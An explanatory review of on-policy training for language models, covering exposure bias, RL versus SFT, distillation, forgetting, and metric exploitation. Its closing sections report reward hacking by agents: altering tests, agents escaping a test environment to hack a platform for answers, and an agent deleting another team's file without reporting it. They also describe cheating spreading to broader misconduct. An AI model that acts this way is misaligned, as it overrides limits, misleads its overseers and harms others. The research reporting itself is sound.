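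Pang and He also said that GOLD reduces exposure bias because it trains on prefixes from the model, but their derivation contradicts this explanation. GOLD did show less of the damage usually blamed on exposure bias. In human ratings of 736 generated questions, quality fell beyond about 14 words for the teacher-forced model but stayed about the same for GOLD. If exposure bias caused the decline, GOLD reduced it without training on faulty prefixes, presumably by making the first mistake less likely. Repetition could also explain the decline, since each model determined the length of its questions and one that starts repeating itself will write a long, poor question.

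### Training only on correct answers

Rejection sampling turns RL into repeated SFT. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the usual log-likelihood loss. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this method, which they call RAFT, with several RL algorithms on maths problems, sampling four answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

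| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Correct | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Correct and wrong | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Correct and wrong | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model without directly lowering the probability of wrong answers. The Llama result is more informative, because Shao and colleagues had raised the same Qwen model's score on one of these tests by 21 points with random rewards.

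RAFT++ differs from RAFT in how it handles stale samples. Each batch of answers is used for several updates, and the model has changed by the later ones. RAFT++ reweights the tokens to account for this and clips large changes, which added 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Those gains are larger than GRPO's remaining lead over RAFT++. Reweighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so the benefit depended on limiting the size of the updates.

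Plain REINFORCE, which gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues attributed this to problems on which all four answers were wrong. In a test on the Llama model, leaving these problems out improved the training reward more than leaving out problems the model always solved. They concluded that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from skipping problems with no correct answers. This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting each group's average reward also gives these problems zero weight, and that change alone did not improve the reward.

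These results show that a model can learn most of what it learns from GRPO by training only on its own correct answers. They provide little evidence about exposure bias, because every method in the table trained the model on its own prefixes. Testing exposure bias would require a comparison with training on correct answers from a fixed source, as in the experiments on forgetting below.

### What the wrong answers add

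RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds and then slowed. By then its entropy had fallen sharply, so it was producing fewer different solutions, and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues raised the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. Training on wrong answers may therefore help mainly by keeping the model's solutions varied.

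Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 7,500 problems and updated the model on only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. The table gives pass@k on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
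|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone produced almost all of GRPO's single-attempt gain on MATH and lost nothing at 256 attempts, where training on correct answers alone lost 5.7 points. The differences in the AIME column for 256 attempts look larger than they are, because the test has only 30 problems and training on wrong answers beat GRPO by one.

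The update explains how a model can improve without training on a single correct answer. Zhu and colleagues penalise a sampled word $i$ by changing the score of every word $j$ as follows:

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, p_i\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=i] - p_j\big)$$

Suppose the model is translating "schloss" and gives "opened" a probability of 0.5, "shut" 0.3 and "closed" 0.2. Only "opened" is wrong. The table shows the probabilities after one update with $\eta = 1$.

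| | opened | shut | closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After penalising "opened" | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| After rewarding "shut" | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Penalising the wrong word raises the probability of both "shut" and "closed", which are equally good. Rewarding "shut" also lowers the probability of "closed", and repeating this update would eventually remove "closed". Most of the loss that Yue and colleagues found when RL-trained models had many attempts comes from reinforcing the successes they happened to sample in training.

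The two halves differed even more on Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reasoning switched off. GRPO and training on wrong answers both raised its MATH score to about 94%, close to the 94.5% it reached with reasoning switched on. Training on correct answers did not improve the score, apparently because it strengthened the model's usual way of answering in that mode, whereas penalizing wrong answers moved probability toward the better method the model already knew.

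That result limits what we can conclude from RAFT++. Training only on correct answers is enough when the model's usual approach is worth strengthening, but it may not be enough when the model has a better approach that it rarely uses.

The two papers also seem to disagree about problems that the model always gets wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that training on them was harmful, while Zhu and colleagues included them and got good results. The starting models may explain the difference. Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability to the alternatives that were already likely under the model. The Qwen model already solved 63% of MATH problems, so many of its alternatives were good. The Llama model averaged 13% on its tests, so a penalty would often have replaced one wrong answer with another. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge.

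*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. This would make sense if penalties are most useful on errors the model is likely to make. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, however, all the wrong answers came from the model being trained, so exposure bias can't explain why training on them preserved variety and training on correct answers did not.

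### A teacher's targets on the student's own text

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher sets targets on the student's own text, tests exposure bias more directly. Dhakal and colleagues describe GKD, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024, and similar methods as ways to reduce the mismatch between training and use, at the cost of generating text during training. In a common version, each token gets its own credit:

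$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes "She shut the door loudly". If both models give "shut" a probability of 0.5, its credit is zero. If the student gives "loudly" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, its credit is −3.9. The method therefore penalizes the word that is at fault, provided the teacher's probabilities identify it correctly. Because on-policy distillation changes both the prefixes and the credit, its success alone can't show which change mattered.

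*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which tokens the student learns from, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked at least as well as training on all of it. Training on only the last 30% taught the student very little.

This result does not fit well with the usual account of exposure bias. A student's text differs most from its teacher's near the end, where earlier mistakes have had time to take effect. If the main benefit came from training on unfamiliar prefixes, the last part of the text should have been especially useful. The result fits better with the idea that on-policy training makes early mistakes less likely.

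The teacher may also have provided poor targets for the later tokens. When it completed answers the student had started, its accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's as the student's part grew longer. With better targets, the student might have learned a lot from late prefixes. The teacher may have reasoned correctly from the student's wrong steps, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that unfamiliar text impaired its reasoning.

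The paper proposes giving each token less weight as the disagreement before it accumulates:

$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |A_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |A_k|}$$

If disagreement is spread evenly, the weight falls steadily from 1 at the start to about 0 at the end. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 21.4% to 48.0%, and the weighted version raised it to 49.7%. The paper's headline gain of 6.9 points was measured at the tenth training step, so the weighting mostly makes learning faster.

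*Backtracking When It Strays* addresses the same problem, which it calls reversed exposure bias. Part of its evidence is that students assigned higher probability than their teachers did to tokens the students had generated. But on text sampled from the student, the average gap in log-probability is the KL divergence from student to teacher, which is positive whenever the two models differ. The gap would exist even if the teacher's predictions were perfect after every prefix.

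In the remedy, the teacher scores each step the student writes. When a score falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain, the program finds the step where the score dropped most sharply and has the teacher continue from just before it. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. The student therefore practises noticing and repairing mistakes, while the teacher never has to continue from faulty reasoning. The method improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. Practice in recovery may thus have some value, though the corrections are also useful new training material.

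For its cross-lingual task, *Distill Where the Student Goes* combined a reward with a teacher's targets, applying both to the student's own text. RL with the reward alone lowered the rate at which the model answered in the user's language by up to 27 percentage points, even though the reward included a term for using that language. Adding the teacher prevented these drops, and the combination scored higher overall than either signal alone. Both versions of RL trained on the student's own prefixes, so training on such prefixes was not enough to keep the model in the right language.

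### Why RL forgets less

The most consistent advantage of on-policy training is that it preserves abilities outside the training task. Shenfeld and colleagues used RL and SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and measured performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. As the models got better at the new task, those trained with RL kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with SFT lost more and more, most steeply on maths.

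RL had no KL penalty in these experiments, so the penalty can't be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues then used the chemistry task to separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of using wrong answers.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

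The difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against Lai and colleagues, who had credited RL's resistance to forgetting to negative examples. The left column is the cleaner comparison because REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is SFT on the model's own correct answers. SimPO and GRPO, by contrast, use different losses. The researchers chose SimPO because directly lowering the probability of wrong answers made training unstable.

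Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* by changing the algorithm. Plain REINFORCE could resist forgetting as well as GRPO, which calculates credit differently. They concluded that on-policy data protects performance on old tasks, while the credit calculation mainly affects how much the model gains on the new one.

Why would a model's own answers protect its other abilities? Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely tracked how far training had moved the model on the new task, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $p_0$ is the starting model. Training on correct samples tends to keep this movement small. Among all distributions that are always right, the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$ is the starting model with its wrong answers removed:

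$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, r(y)}{P_0(\text{correct})}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = -\log P_0(\text{correct})$$

Suppose the model solves a problem with one method 8% of the time and with another 2%. If we keep only its correct answers, the methods' shares become 80% and 20%, and the divergence from the original model is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.3$. Training it to always use the rarer method raises the divergence to at least 3.9, and training it to always write a solution it would have produced once in a million attempts raises it to 13.8. SFT on solutions from another source can require a change this large even when the model could already solve the problem its own way.

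They prove that policy gradient training reaches the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, under conditions that real networks don't strictly meet. The theorem also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. The two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in a small test, so this mismatch is more a gap in the theory than a contradiction.

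That test used a small image network. The researchers trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, counting any digit of the correct parity as right. For a picture of a 4, for example, any even digit was right. SFT used arbitrary labels of the correct parity, while RL rewarded any digit of that parity. RL again preserved the old skill, recognising clothing, better than SFT did.

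The training targets alone were enough to cause forgetting here, which is strong evidence against exposure bias as its general cause. The network gives one label per picture and never takes its own output as input, so it has no prefixes that could differ between training and use.

When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions and used them for SFT, the network forgot less than it did with RL. In a language model, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Developers can therefore avoid forgetting without RL, but RL finds suitable targets without anyone having to calculate them.

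One of Chen and colleagues' results fits this account less well. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model caused severe forgetting, although those answers come from exactly the distribution that the formula gives. This is probably because the formula describes the whole distribution, while the model trains on only a limited set of samples from it. Repeated passes over that set can make the model favour those particular answers, which moves it further from its starting point than necessary. Fresh samples would keep correcting this. Chen and colleagues found that generating new data at the start of each pass reduced forgetting, though RL, which samples at every step, remained the most effective.

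The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also weaker in language models than in the small network. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the network and 71% in the language models. Measures of parameter change explained at most 58% in the network. Nobody has yet shown how a large shift on one task damages performance on another.

### When checking is easier than writing

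*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of RL's advantage that doesn't depend on exposure bias. It starts from a puzzle about learning from human preferences. A reward model's grades can't contain any information about people's preferences beyond what was in the pairs of answers it learned from, so a developer should lose nothing by training the language model on those pairs directly.

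Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues proved that training on this loss has the same solution as training with a reward model, if the language model and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

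In practice, offline and online training gave different results. Both versions used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise posts. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries by a margin of roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. The optimiser, settings and number of updates were the same, so the difference came from the training pairs.

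Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can then learn a good rule from limited data, and online training only has to find a model that scores well under it. Offline training has to learn how to write good summaries directly from the same data, which is harder. As evidence that judging is simpler, they showed that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

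They tested the theory by limiting summaries to two words, which removed the difference in difficulty. Online training then gained at most about one point. But exposure bias predicts the same result, since a two-word text has almost no prefix in which to make a mistake.

Their other test separates the two explanations better. They kept summaries at full length but defined quality as ROUGE-L overlap with a particular human summary, which makes grading a summary in effect as hard as writing that human summary. Online training brought no improvement, even though the model still trained on its own prefixes. If exposure bias were the whole explanation, there should have been some gain. Exposure bias may still contribute, because a reward model without access to the human summary may grade poorly, and good prefixes can't make up for poor grades.

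Another of their proofs shows why the grades matter so much. It concerns a method that treats human text as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. In a simple version of this method, the average update is the same as in SFT, because the samples' contribution averages to zero. A model's own text can change the average update only if something distinguishes better samples from worse ones.

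One experiment suggests that the source of the text matters. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the starting model and judged by GPT-4o. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as a round of online DPO from the same start, so the online advantage in that round disappeared. A further round of online DPO, starting from the offline-trained model, still helped. These results fit the idea that training pairs are most useful when they resemble what the current model writes, and a reward model makes it easy to keep producing such pairs.

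Swamy and colleagues also doubt the traditional argument that on-policy training teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, because a language model can't delete a word it has written. This objection is good for short summaries but weaker for reasoning models, which can revise an earlier step.

The puzzle about information does not arise for maths problems with known answers, because a program that checks new attempts adds information that the original demonstrations did not contain. Checking the final answer is also far easier than solving the problem, so the theory predicts a clear benefit from RL. It predicts an even larger benefit for agents that must plan many steps ahead. Exposure bias also predicts a large benefit there, so success on long agent tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would use long outputs that are as hard to judge as to write, with grades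 that are known to be accurate.

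## What did optimising BLEU and ROUGE foretell about side effects?

Researchers who trained translation and summarization models on BLEU or ROUGE never had scores they knew to be accurate. This training removed the mismatch between the loss and the metric but left one between the metric and what readers want. By 2017, a summarizer had reached its best ROUGE score by writing its least readable summaries. The older work therefore gave good reason to expect that language models would exploit flaws in their rewards, but no reason to expect that a model that learned to cheat on one task would then behave badly on others.

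### Each reward improved its own metric

In summarization, the choice of reward affected both MIXER's BLEU and ROUGE-2 scores, and each version did best on the metric used as its reward.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, ROUGE-2 as reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, BLEU as reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Rewarding BLEU also brought about two-thirds of the ROUGE-2 gain that came from rewarding ROUGE-2 directly, while rewarding ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU below its starting level. The metrics' definitions suggest a reason. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as a measure of recall, so extra words could never lower it. For example, the reference headline "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action" has five pairs of neighbouring words. The output "greece risks bankruptcy" contains two of them and scores 0.4. Adding ten irrelevant words leaves that score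 unchanged, although only two of the output's 12 pairs now match the reference. BLEU would fall sharply because it measures the share of the output that matches.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) ran into a similar problem in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* when they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence, so the team switched to ROUGE-L.

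### Higher BLEU, unchanged human ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a reward without that loophole. Its GLEU score is the lower of precision and recall, both calculated from matching runs of one to four words. The researchers first trained the model with maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then with RL, using the mean reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline.

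RL raised the average BLEU score of eight English–French models from 38.95 to 39.92. The English–German score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although BLEU on the development set had risen by about 0.4. The researchers then combined eight English–French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
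| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At the same rate, the 0.81 BLEU points from RL would have raised the rating by about 0.14 points, but it fell by 0.02. This comparison is rough, because BLEU may not relate to quality in the same way for different kinds of system. The paper offers three possible reasons why the rating didn't improve: too few rated sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. Its experiments can't distinguish between them. Google's researchers were doubtful enough about RL to leave it out of their experiments on production data.

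Another result from the same paper suggests that some of the BLEU gain from RL was a real improvement that a better beam search could also provide. The researchers had added two terms to beam search, one correcting its preference for short translations and one favouring translations that cover the whole source sentence. Without RL, the best settings of these terms raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but after RL they raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. RL therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with the tuned version. The researchers think RL had taught the model not to leave out or repeat parts of the source, which matters to readers, but the tuned search already prevented many of these errors.

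A higher score doesn't always mean that the model has exploited the metric. The two readers in Shen and colleagues' study clearly preferred translations from minimum risk training, but BLEU had risen by five to seven points in that language pair. A gain of less than one point on a strong system is much weaker evidence that a reader would notice a difference.

### The best ROUGE score and the least readable summaries

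Paulus and colleagues found a conflict between ROUGE scores and human ratings. They trained a recurrent network on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, first with maximum likelihood and then with self-critical training, using ROUGE-L as the reward. They trained a third model with both losses. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had produced them.

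| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with RL alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. One of its summaries, of an article about a Formula 1 race, began with two sensible sentences and then broke into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the summary from maximum likelihood training and 44.0 for the one from training with both losses. ROUGE-L counts words that appear in the same order as in the reference, even if they aren't adjacent, so fragments can match the reference without forming sentences.

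The result also bears on exposure bias, one of the two reasons Paulus and colleagues gave for using RL. The RL-only model trained entirely on its own prefixes in this stage, yet it produced most of its broken sentences toward the end of the summary, where accumulated errors should have done the most harm. Training on its own words improved the model's ROUGE score but didn't make the text coherent, because the reward didn't measure coherence.

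Other researchers took the warning seriously. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the RL-only model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

Coarse credit assignment causes random drift, but exploiting a metric pushes the model in a consistent direction because the bad outputs do score higher. Finer credit assignment would only have identified more accurately which fragments raised ROUGE and reinforced them faster.

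### Mixing in the old loss

The remedy in both papers was to keep some teacher forcing. With both objectives written as losses, Google's version and Paulus and colleagues' version are:

$$L_{\text{Google}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha L_{\text{ML}},\ \ \alpha = 0.017 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Paulus}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}},\ \ \gamma = 0.9984$$

The maximum likelihood term has a tiny coefficient in both formulas, but the coefficients exaggerate the imbalance because the likelihood and RL losses have different scales. Suppose a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05 ROUGE. Under the second formula, each word of the sample gets a weight of about 0.05 and each word of the reference gets 0.0016, a ratio of about 31 to 1 rather than the coefficients' 624 to 1. The RL updates also change sign from sample to sample and partly cancel, while the likelihood updates always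 push toward human text. This is probably why such a small term affected readability so much.

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the mixed loss kept just over half of RL's ROUGE-1 gain over maximum likelihood. On *New York Times* articles it kept nearly all of the gain, scoring 47.03, compared with 47.22 for RL alone and 44.26 for maximum likelihood, but Paulus and colleagues did not collect readability ratings for that dataset. The paper reports no spread for its readability ratings, so the mixed model's 0.28-point lead over maximum likelihood may be due to chance, but the 2.58-point drop under RL alone is much too large for chance to explain.

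Readable summaries could still be wrong. The mixed model's summary of the race article described the driver Jenson Button as someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The likelihood term rewards text that resembles a human summary, and a false sentence can resemble one as closely as a true sentence can.

### The KL penalty

A likelihood term needs reference texts, which are expensive or missing for many tasks. OpenAI's Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the starting model itself as the anchor, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They subtracted a penalty from the reward of each sampled text:

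$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the model's outputs, this is the KL penalty from the opening section, with $p_0$ as the starting model. It applies directly to whatever the model writes, whereas the likelihood term discourages fragments only indirectly. If the starting model would produce a string of fragments once in a million attempts and training raises that to one in two, the log ratio is 13.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is 1.31. They had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs, so the fragments would need to score well above normal summaries to outweigh the penalty.

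Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward is reliable. In their style tasks it also defined part of the goal, since they asked people to judge only how happy or descriptive a passage was and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ could diverge by very different amounts, so they sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training. If the divergence exceeded its target by 20% or more, the program raised $\beta$ by 2% at each step, and it lowered $\beta$ in the same way when the divergence was too small.

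The KL penalty was already standard in 2022, when Korbak and colleagues wrote that its motivation was not widely understood. They explained training with the penalty as matching a reweighted version of the starting model. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) still describes the penalty as usual in RL fine-tuning, but proposes weakening it at tokens where the starting model was uncertain, so that the model can explore more. This did better than the ordinary penalty on addition problems with more digits than the model had trained on. A reward for exact answers is hard to exploit, so weakening the penalty is less risky on these problems than it would be with ROUGE.

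### People as the metric

Ziegler and colleagues also replaced the metric, using a reward model trained to predict which of four outputs labellers would choose as best. They then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the reward model's predictions. One task was to write happy continuations, for which an existing classifier of positive product reviews was a close but inadequate measure of happiness in fiction. A model trained on 5,000 human choices beat a model trained on the classifier in 77% of cases.

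The results for summarization were different. The table covers the news articles, and its last column gives the share of articles for which labellers preferred the RL-only model's summary to the one in that row.

| Summary from | Average ROUGE | Whole sentences copied | Accurate summaries | Preferred RL-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.6 | | 6 of 30 | 91% |
| SFT | 31.1 | | 19 of 30 | 80% |
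| RL only | 28.7 | 98% | 29 of 30 | |
| SFT, then RL | 31.6 | 30% | 20 of 30 | 74% |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.6 | 100% | | 40% |
| Human writers | | | | 84% |

The RL-only model had learned to copy sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by humans and to those from the SFT model, which had a higher ROUGE score, but they liked the article's first three sentences even more.

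Copying can be a sensible response to the instructions, because labellers had to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a sentence copied from the article is usually true. The researchers' check of 30 summaries per model supports this: 29 were accurate for the RL-only model and 20 for the one that began with SFT. But accuracy doesn't easily explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because that was quick, and that the model had learned to copy as a result. On a similar task with Reddit posts, labellers picked the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, when random choice would give 25%.

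The KL penalty could do little about this, because copied sentences are fluent and the pretrained model already produced some. Suppose ordinary summaries have a true quality of 0.7 and the reward model grades them correctly, while flawed ones have a true quality of 0.2 but get a grade of 0.9. At the optimum, given by the reweighted target from the opening section, training multiplies the odds of a flawed summary by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where 0.2 is the difference between the two grades.

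| Share of flawed summaries at the start | $\beta$ | Share after training | Average grade | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 96% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 45% | 0.79 | 0.47 |

A strong penalty keeps a rare exploit rare, but with a weak one the grade rises while quality collapses, which researchers call over-optimisation. If the exploit is already common, it grows to nearly half of all outputs even under the strong penalty.

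A reward model has its own version of exposure bias. It is trained on texts from one model but then scores texts from another, which RL keeps changing to get higher scores. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting new human choices during training. On both summarization tasks, labellers preferred the resulting summaries, by about 65% to 35%, to those produced using a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries. But collecting labels and training both models at the same time made bugs and careless labelling hard to catch, so the team recommended collecting labels in batches.

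*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected human comparisons in batches. Its procedure resembles the one OpenAI later used for InstructGPT and starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, the kind that copied far less in the earlier study. People compare pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current model, the original model and human writers, and the cycle can repeat. Each new batch can expose flaws that emerged in the last round of training, but only if the people comparing the summaries notice them.

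### Agents that cheat

Exploiting the reward is now usually called reward hacking. Agents that run code have many more ways to do it than a summarizer had, such as altering the test used to grade them or finding and copying the answers. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

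Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table gives cheating rates for eight of the 20 models.

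| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The deleted file resembles the broken summaries of 2017 because in both cases the system met the stated measure, free space or ROUGE, by sacrificing something the measure left out. The rates also vary, including an eightfold difference between two of Google's models, so current training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating.

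These figures don't show that RL causes the cheating, because the tracker doesn't compare models before and after RL. They may also undercount it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a language model to search its own test records for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model can miss cases.

The older work explains why RL should be more prone than SFT to exploiting flaws in the grader. A model that copies demonstrations has no grader to exploit, though it will copy any cheating in them. RL searches for outputs that score well, whether because they are good or because the scoring is flawed. The difference shrinks when developers choose the SFT examples by their scores, as in rejection sampling, because flaws in the grader then affect which examples the model copies.

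### A habit that spreads

The summarizer that wrote fragments could only summarize, so researchers could not use it to test whether exploiting ROUGE would change its behaviour on other tasks. Researchers in the translation era had no way to observe such an effect and no theory that predicted one. The idea came from AI safety researchers. Anthropic, for example, had investigated in a controlled setting whether specification gaming, which satisfies the letter of a goal but not its spirit, could lead to worse behaviour.

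In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with RL in a realistic setting, using coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments. Models that discovered how to cheat on these tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which cheating learned in training led to more serious misconduct.

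The size of the effect outside Anthropic is less certain. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for it in other environments and qualified their title with "(Some)". In the discussion of their post, participants agreed that the results on inoculation prompting were hard to interpret because rates of misconduct were low and error bars were wide. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, in the hope that it won't take cheating as a sign of what kind of assistant it is.

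Pretraining explains this spread better than exposure bias or credit assignment does. A mismatch in prefixes could make a model clumsy in unfamiliar situations, but not dishonest, and there is no reason for the drift from coarse credit to favour misconduct. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat and what else they do, so rewarding it for cheating may also strengthen the other traits it associates with cheats. The insecure-code experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues supports this explanation, and it used SFT, so the effect does not require RL. With RL, though, nobody has to write the bad examples, because the model finds them itself whenever the grader accepts them.

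Cheating can carry over to new problems without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents built on six leading models shared a record of their work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Like the models that repeated their own arithmetic mistakes, these agents responded to what they had already seen. So a developer who sees an agent cheat on a new task can't assume it learned to cheat in RL.

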